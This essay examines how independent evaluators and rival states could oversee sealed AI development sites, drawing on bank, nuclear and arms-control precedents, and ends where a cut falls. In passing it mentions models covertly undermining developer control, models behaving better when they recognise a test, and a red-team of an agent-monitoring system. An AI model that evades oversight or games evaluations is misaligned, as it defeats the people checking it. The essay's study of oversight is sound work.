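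The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners inside the largest ones. The examiners may look into any of a bank's affairs, but their findings are secret because regulators fear that bad news could start a run on the bank. An examiner who discloses them can face criminal charges. The public therefore has to trust the examiners' judgement without seeing it, much as it would at a sealed AI site.

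Inspectors who share a building with the people they check may come to see things their way, or hope to work for them later. NRC inspectors normally stay at a plant for no more than seven years, and they are not allowed to own shares in nuclear companies. Bank regulators usually move their lead examiners about every five years, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. The drawback of rotation is that each newcomer needs time to learn how a complicated plant or bank works.

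Even so, resident overseers have missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. NRC inspectors had received a report about the acid deposits two years earlier but had not grasped its importance. The owner had also given the NRC false information, and in 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

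JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept information from them and that they had overlooked warnings in reports they did receive. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had listed 31 unresolved problems there but had not forced the bank to fix them.

### What an AI evaluator needs to see

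The most detailed public study of the security risks of giving evaluators access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from RUSI, a British defence research institute. It distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. This can reveal some dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but an evaluator can try only a limited number of questions, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

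Grey-box access adds partial views of how the model reached an answer, such as its raw written reasoning and the probability it gave each possible next word. Evaluators may also be able to train the model further. For example, they could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests to find out what a thief could do with it. With white-box access, they can read the weights, the activity inside the model and the training data, so they could check whether developers had accidentally rewarded deception during training.

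None of this shows how the company uses the model or responds to warnings. To assess that, evaluators need incident logs, internal messages and conversations with staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Outside testing used to focus on models about to go on sale. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. But these tests can come too late if a company has already used a model internally for months. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and information on how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and did not tie its work to a product launch.

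The law gives little guidance on how much access is enough. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues point out that the term has no agreed meaning.

### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 people from AI companies, evaluators, governments and the security industry, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individual consultations. Google, whose views may differ from theirs, funded the project. They considered only private evaluators of closed models, so their ratings do not cover government inspectors.

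They list seven kinds of access. An evaluator may question the model, read its internals, change its internals, or see its settings. The others are access to training and evaluation data, to the tools connected to the model, and to the computers it runs on. The matrix compares these with seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of the methods behind it
- manipulation of the model, for example by planting a hidden backdoor
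- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- theft of an evaluator's passwords
- access that stays open after the work has ended

An eighth column covers the use of the model to cause harm, which might follow from these. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium means the access helps considerably, and low means it contributes little. Some of the ratings follow.

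| Kind of access | Model theft | Reconstructing methods | Manipulation | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
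| Evaluation results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Questioning a model carries a medium risk of theft because of distillation. Someone who sees only the training data can't steal the model but may learn how to build a similar one. Hurel and colleagues consider changing the model's internals the riskiest form of access overall, and questioning the model and seeing evaluation results the least risky. This is encouraging for accountability because evaluation results are among the things overseers most need.

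The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples did not involve evaluators. An exception is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and which soon appeared in full on a file-sharing network. Google, as a developer, has an interest in how strict the rules on access become, although Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions. A bigger limitation is that the matrix rates only the danger of each kind of access, not what an evaluator would miss without it, so a company could refuse every request rated "high" and still appear to follow good practice.

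Most of the recommended controls are familiar from other security work. Evaluators would work on machines that cannot export data, log in with hardware keys, and lose their access automatically on a fixed date. The developer would screen the evaluators and log their sessions. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and to report any breach, or any dangerous ability they discovered, within a set number of hours. In return, the developer could promise not to sue them for research done in good faith. A site built to the SL5 Standard would already have many of the technical controls.

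### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and cited the supervisors inside banks as a precedent. The work had started by 15 October, when Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators on more limited terms.

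Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

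METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early test of how redaction works, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. METR could still list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss.

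Readers still learned something they could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version was less certain and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

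Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic, arguing that it has too few people, is too close to the industry and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks similar ties would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit.

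The point about authority is the most serious because, unlike a bank, Anthropic can remove the people examining it. The team of six is also small compared with the 65 examiners who missed JPMorgan's losses. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic within weeks of moving in, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

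| Evaluator | Task | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Six people with company laptops and internal tools | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; selected models, records and employees | Redactions of confidential evidence; OpenAI must confirm facts learned only from employees |
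| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Watching and debugging training by studying model internals | Researchers inside the company with their own analysis software | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

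OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, but it could keep unfavorable findings from the public until after a product launch.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the unusual conditions on Apollo Research's use of what OpenAI employees say. Apollo can publish important information from an engineer only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats its right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

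Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes that OpenAI's executives fail to settle.

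An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and lends it devices and desks. METR has accepted free access and model use from several AI companies. It also announced in August that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since the main readers of the research are OpenAI's own staff.

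In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

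This restriction seems particularly damaging so soon after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says he was fired over how he communicated with METR. An employee with a worrying story would have to notify the company before sharing it. Early in December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from definitively answering its main questions.

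### How much risk six more people add

A security officer could object that every evaluator is one more person who might steal something. If 1,000 cleared employees each have the same small chance, p, of committing a serious theft or leak in a given year, the expected number of incidents that year is 1,000p. Adding six evaluators who are each as risky as an employee raises it to 1,006p, an increase of 0.6 per cent.

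Suppose each of 1,000 people at a site independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an incident in a given year. The chance of at least one incident is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.52 per cent. Adding six evaluators with the same individual risk raises it to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁶, or about 9.57 per cent. The evaluators would offset this increase if their work helped the site reduce everyone's risk by 0.6 per cent, which is plausible. AI agents with access to sensitive systems can be insiders too, and in autumn 2026 METR described how one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

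But evaluators may be riskier than the average employee. If each is ten times as risky, the increase is 6 per cent rather than 0.6 per cent. They could be riskier because a good evaluator has to see many parts of the work, which compartmentation prevents most employees from doing. If only 50 employees have that broad a view, six evaluators increase that group by 12 per cent. METR also works inside two rival companies, so a spy who recruited one well-placed member of its staff might learn secrets from both.

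Evaluators also have their own offices, which may be easier to break into than the site. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. If evaluators had to keep all their notes at the site, a break-in at their own office would reveal much less.

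For some secrets, k could be close to zero. An evaluator who can question a model but cannot copy its weights adds very little to the risk of weight theft. The risk to algorithmic secrets is harder to reduce because evaluators, like employees, remember what they read. Fixed terms and restrictions on moving to a competitor would help, and OpenAI's programme includes cooling-off periods.

### Working behind an air gap

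Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators into ordinary offices, and those evaluators can go home, call a colleague and look something up. An air-gapped site would make each part of their work harder.

Independent evaluators would first have to pass the site's strictest vetting or work under escort. Whoever controls the vetting can keep out an awkward critic and call it a security decision. OpenAI already approves each member of Transluce's team, and at a classified site the government would decide whom to admit, with little review by the courts. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by having a larger pool of evaluators cleared in advance and letting an outside body choose whom to send. A rule admitting only US citizens would also exclude much of the available expertise; Apollo Research, for example, started in London.

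Escorts would be a poor substitute for full vetting, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise her manager to an evaluator while security staff listen. For much the same reason, nuclear inspectors can arrive at a plant unannounced and walk around it on their own.

Evaluators also bring test questions and software, which would have to go through the site's staging area. Staff there could read the questions and train the model to pass. To prevent this, the site could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before the tests arrive, since any later change would produce a different fingerprint. The evaluators would then need access to its logs to confirm that the model they tested was the one the site's researchers used.

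A large test can produce more transcripts than six people could read, so evaluators normally use AI models to search them. Behind an air gap, they would have to either bring in a model that anyone can download, which may be too weak to spot subtle deception, or rely on one of the site's own models, which may share the faults they are looking for.

Evaluators could easily send out a written report despite a bandwidth cap. The difficulty is who may redact it first. At a private site, the company would make the redactions, and its commercial interests may influence what it calls sensitive. At a classified site, government officials would make them, and those officials might work for the same department as the project's managers. They could also classify the fact that they had redacted anything, so evaluators would lose the right that METR and Apollo have to tell readers about redactions.

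If a sealed site adopted some of the present terms, the public would learn nothing from the evaluation. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI only uses internally, and a sealed project might never release a model. The evaluator's full report would then reach only the project's own board. For a national project, the unredacted report should also go to cleared overseers outside the department that runs it, so that they can challenge any redactions. The evaluators should keep the right to publish their overall conclusion and to say whether missing evidence affected it. A rival state would gain very little from learning that evaluators disagreed with a safety decision, but Congress would know to ask why.

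## How rival states respond to a secret site, and what can be verified

Congress can send a cleared overseer into a sealed AI site, but a rival government can't. The rival can photograph the buildings from space and estimate their power use, but it has to guess what the models inside can do. Governments tend to assume the worst when a wrong guess could be fatal, so the isolation that stops a rival from stealing a model may also make it overestimate the danger. The closest precedent is biological weapons research, because defensive and offensive laboratories do much of the same work.

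### Three secret biodefense projects

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but lets members keep germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. It does not define defensive research, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined, then employed tens of thousands of people to work on germ weapons, and it still denied the programme after the accident at Sverdlovsk. Ken Alibek, once the programme's deputy head, wrote that he had long believed the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. He changed his mind only in December 1991, after touring American sites and finding no weapons work.

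The United States, too, had secret biological research by the end of that decade. Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed three projects in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (*The New York Times*, 4 September 2001).

| Project | Agency | What it built or planned | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997–2000 | CIA | A copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse | To measure how well the bomb spread germs |
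| Bacchus, 1999–2000 | Pentagon | A small germ factory in Nevada, made from parts anyone could buy | To see how easily terrorists could build one unnoticed |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | A genetically altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described; not yet made in September 2001 | To test whether the American vaccine worked against it |

The CIA built its own bomb only after its spies had failed to buy one. The bomb and the Nevada factory both used harmless substitutes for the germs. Jefferson would have involved real anthrax, because Russia had repeatedly promised a sample of its strain but never sent one.

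Officials disagreed about whether the bomb was legal. The treaty's rule on germs has an exception for protective purposes, but a separate rule bans equipment designed to use germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". CIA lawyers argued that the agency's intent was defensive. A State Department official answered that the ban covered even part of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. A review led by a White House lawyer sided with the CIA while the project was under way, but officials later reopened the question and could not agree.

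The secrecy also kept the projects from people who might have noticed how they looked when taken together. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the factory to the White House, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programmes. Some conceded that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had built a germ bomb and a germ factory while planning to make a stronger anthrax.

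The reaction abroad was mild. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that European governments had said nothing publicly, though one European official worried that other countries could now more easily pass off suspicious work as defence. A news digest by the Acronym Institute (2001) includes an Associated Press headline from 5 September, "US anthrax plan worries Russians". A week after the revelations, terrorists attacked New York and Washington, and the anthrax letters soon followed, which made American biodefence seem much more reasonable. The case shows how secret defensive work can look like cheating, but it is weak evidence that such suspicions lead to conflict.

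### Declarations that nobody checks

To reassure one another, members of the convention have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories since the late 1980s, and in 1991 they added a form for biodefence programmes. No one verifies the declarations or punishes a country that files none. Around 2001, well under half of the members filed one in a typical year. The United States filed but left out these three projects. A rival could not have detected the omission by reading the declaration, and once the projects became public in September 2001, it had reason to doubt the rest.

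A draft agreement would have made some declarations compulsory and let international inspectors visit the declared sites. Those sites would probably have included the Ohio laboratory of Battelle, the contractor that tested the CIA's bomb and was due to make the new anthrax. The Bush administration rejected the draft in the summer of 2001. Officials told Miller and colleagues that protecting the secret projects was a significant reason. Brugger reports that a Pentagon spokeswoman denied this and said the draft would have made biodefence very hard.

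Opponents of the draft also feared that inspections would show enemies where the United States was most vulnerable. That worry was reasonable, and the builders of an AI site would share it. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret projects "foolish, but not illegal". He thought such research could be justified but that governments should do it openly, because openness is evidence of good intentions.

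### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival could watch a sealed AI project grow without knowing how close it was to a decisive advance, whereas a germ factory can stay hidden in an ordinary building. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would act without waiting to find out. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

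Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. They argue that rivals, threatened in both cases, would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that no state would try to gain sole control because it would know this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

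MAIM depends on striking first, unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on a state being able to strike back after an attack. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles. The other side could back down at each step. The clearest trigger would be a large number of AI systems doing AI research without people.

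MAIM depends on each side being able to see and damage the other's project, and a site built to SL5 would make both harder. An air gap blocks foreign hackers from sabotaging a training run as well as from copying the weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept much of this and advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

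Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, describes the same conflict in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state can discourage an attack by protecting its AI projects or by reassuring its rival, but some forms of reassurance require leaving the projects exposed. He adds that China might not want to attack. It might prefer to let American companies develop the technology first, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster, in which case a sealed site would mainly attract more spies.

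### Could a rival see it coming?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are easy to count, but counting them reveals little about better methods. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because the company had trained it cheaply. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it. And spying to measure a rival's progress looks the same as spying to steal its technology, so the rival would try to stop both.

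Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a sealed project has a 2 per cent chance of being close to a decisive advance in a given year. The rival's analysts would notice 90 per cent of the time if it were, but they would also raise the alarm 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

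These numbers are invented, but most alarms will be wrong whenever the danger is rare and the evidence is indirect. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

Sabotage might not stop a project either. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that developers who discover a spoiled training run can restart from an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A delay seems unlikely to deter a government that believes the winner of the AI race will rule the world. *Refining MAIM* also argues that the plan to use threats to obtain inspections is circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect.

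Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies ambiguous signs and worries about acting too late. His argument about targets applies better to today's scattered industry than to a single national project, because a government that moved its best researchers and chips to one place would make a strike look more practical.

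Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is true of poor visibility, which would frighten a rival with or without a written doctrine. They also argue that vague warnings can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But the start of automated research inside a sealed building, unlike an attack on a power grid, is not obvious when it happens.

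RAND researchers have proposed calmer alternatives. Mazarr wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their societies more resilient to AI-related harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes strengthening the American industry against attack and preparing defences against whatever a rival's AI makes possible. This approach depends less on knowing exactly what the rival is doing. The American government has no settled position yet, and *AI Security Priorities* lists a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as still missing.

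People on both sides of this argument would welcome reliable information about a rival's project. In 2026, for example, the Trump administration asked companies to pause their work on breaking encryption. A foreign government that had heard of the request could not have confirmed that the work had stopped. The practical problem is how to prove something like this without opening the site to outsiders.

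### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can block a request it considers abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Otherwise, international inspectors first watch the site's exits and may check departing vehicles. The host must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

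The host can still protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under the rules for "managed access", it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, which avoids revealing the recipe for a legal product. If there are too many sensitive rooms to open, inspectors may choose a certain number at random to inspect. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

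This works in theory because the secrets and the evidence are usually in different places. Inspectors looking for nerve gas need to see the tanks and pipes, so the host can show them those and switch off the computers without revealing much else. At an AI site, the secrets and the evidence are both on the computers. The host could also delete a model or move it to another building long before 108 hours had passed, whereas chemicals tend to leave traces. AI inspectors would therefore need records that were started before they arrived.

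Managed access also has a limited track record. Inspectors have used similar methods on thousands of routine visits to declared sites, but no government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared being inspected in return, or being embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear disarmament raises a harder version of the problem. An inspector watching a country dismantle a warhead needs to know that the warhead is real, but any measurement detailed enough to prove this could reveal its design. In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

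The inspector needs a genuine warhead for comparison, which could be taken from a deployed missile that the inspector picks at random. A machine fires neutrons through this warhead, and later through the one due for dismantling. A row of detectors stands behind each warhead, and neutrons passing through them leave small bubbles. The pattern of bubbles would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads every detector with bubbles beforehand. It chooses the number for each detector so that all the totals should be the same if the warhead is genuine.

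For example, suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles, and a fake warhead lets through a different pattern of neutrons.

| Detector | Bubbles loaded in advance | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 700 | 800 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If the warhead is genuine, every total is about 1,000, which reveals nothing about its shape. Random variation would normally shift a total by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a difference of 200 is a clear sign of a fake. The numbers loaded in advance must also vary randomly, or the scatter in the totals could reveal part of the pattern.

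The host might try to cheat by loading detectors to suit the fake. It therefore has to supply two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which set goes behind which warhead. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, it has an even chance of guessing the arrangement. After five repetitions with fresh detectors, its chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

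Glaser and his co-authors first showed by computer simulation that the method should work. In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston tested it on patterns of small metal cubes. The test can show that two warheads match, but not how many others a country has hidden elsewhere.

Comparing two copies of an AI model is much easier than comparing warheads, because anyone with access to both files can compute and compare their cryptographic fingerprints. It is harder to learn what the model can do, how the site uses it, and whether a better, undeclared model exists.

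### Which code ran

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that verification can work for AI. Nuclear inspectors at a power station learn little about the host's tanks and aircraft, but AI inspectors might need to see algorithms and training data that the host uses throughout its army and economy, and no state would agree to that. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months and looks for ways to check it confidentially.

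One way is hardware attestation, in which a chip issues a signed statement about the program it is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature.
3. It computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with the key.
4. A verifier compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program.

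The verifier then knows which code ran on that chip without seeing the data or the weights. The signed statement is short enough that even an SL5 site's bandwidth cap would hardly delay it.

Attestation doesn't show whether the approved program is safe, and it doesn't cover chips that the host has not declared. The verifier must also trust the chip's manufacturer. China would hesitate to rely on keys that an American company had installed, and the United States would feel the same about chips from Huawei. People with physical access to similar protected processors have repeatedly extracted secrets from them.

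### How much computing a site used

A large training run needs an enormous amount of computing, so a verifier can compare what a site could have computed with what it says it did. The total number of operations is

number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if the chips run at 40 per cent of top speed. If its declared projects account for only 2.5 × 10²⁶, the undeclared 6 × 10²⁵ is six times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

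The share in use is hard to measure from outside. If power meters could establish only that it was between 30 and 50 per cent, the true total could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶, a range wide enough to hide a very large secret run. Even an error of one percentage point in either direction would be enough to hide a run above the EU threshold. But more precise meters would undo the power-line filtering that the SL5 Standard requires. The two sides would have to agree on readings detailed enough to reveal a hidden training run but too coarse to reveal its methods.

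Verifiers can also check whether a declared training run happened as described. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the verifier repeats a few randomly chosen segments on computers that both sides trust. If 5 per cent of the segments are false and the verifier repeats 60 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. A state could still train another model at an undeclared site, so verifiers would need satellite images, electricity records and a register of advanced chips to look for one.

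Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. As methods improve, a limit that seemed safe when governments agreed on it may soon be too high.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A rival may care more about whether anyone tested a model than about the size of its training run. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) describes a way to test a model when the developer won't show its weights and the auditor won't show the test questions. Both load their files into a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor runs the test, signs the score and a fingerprint of the model, and publishes the result in a public register. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint.

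This kind of attestation would also keep evaluators' questions from the staff of a sealed site. But the signed score does not show that the questions were good or that the model was performing as well as it could. A developer can also make a model more capable after the test without changing its weights, by giving it better tools. Because nobody outside a sealed site can query its internal models, someone would have to install attestation on the machines that run them and send out the signed results.

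### What existed by 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI through its hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed.

| Method | What it could show | What it could not show | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | Which program ran on it | Whether the program is safe; what other chips did | Sold for cloud security; not ready to convince a hostile state about a large training run |
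| Power measurements | Roughly how much computing a site did | What the computing was for | Usable for rough estimates |
| Counting operations on the chip | Total computing, more exactly | Capability; undeclared sites | No working prototype |
| Repeating parts of a training run | That a declared run is accurate | Undeclared runs | Early research |
| Test in a protected processor | A model's score, and that the same model is in use | Whether the test was adequate | Research designs and small pilots |
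| Visits by inspectors | Buildings, chips and wiring | What the software does | Usable now |

Ansari reports estimates that chips with built-in counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If work began in 2026, the chips would become common between 2031 and 2034, several years after the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be ready to seal their sites. Only a few manufacturers can make advanced chips today, and agreeing on new features will be harder once more can, which is another reason not to wait. Ansari thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave a visible trace, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use, even if the hardware could be broken into.

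Some devices could be ready sooner, such as the monitors that Baker and colleagues suggest attaching to the cables between existing chips. Experts from both countries would examine the monitors first. But each one would add foreign-approved equipment inside the perimeter, which a spy might use to steal the weights. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, though many of the necessary devices have yet to be built or tested against determined cheats.

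Until then, governments would have to rely mostly on people. Baker and colleagues list spying, staff interviews and protected whistleblower channels as methods that need no new technology. A treaty could require each government to let employees tell inspectors about specific violations, such as an undeclared training run, without letting them discuss the project's methods. Its success would depend on how many employees knew of a violation and how loyal they were to the project, and strict compartmentation could limit that knowledge to a handful of people.

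## Public consent to work that the public cannot see

Treaty inspectors and cleared overseers check a secret project on behalf of people who cannot enter it. Those people may still bear some of its risks, and usually nobody has asked them whether they accept those risks.

### Having a say and accepting the decision

Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses. In the moral sense, a decision is legitimate if the people it puts at risk had a fair say in it, directly or through representatives. In the descriptive sense, it is legitimate if people accept it, whatever their reasons. A decision can be legitimate in only one of these senses, as when a town votes fairly for an incinerator that half its residents go on resenting, or a dictator builds a popular dam without consulting anyone.

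People cannot vote on, petition against or sue over a project they have never heard of, so secrecy takes away their say at once. It affects their acceptance of the project only later, when they find out about it. Until then nobody protests, and the project's managers can easily mistake ignorance for approval. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that the Manhattan Project shows how secrecy "corrodes public trust". But the public was pleased at first. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of using atomic bombs on Japanese cities, although almost none of them had had a say. People can forgive a great deal of secrecy when it seems to have won a war, at least until they learn what else was kept from them.

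### The democratic case for secrecy

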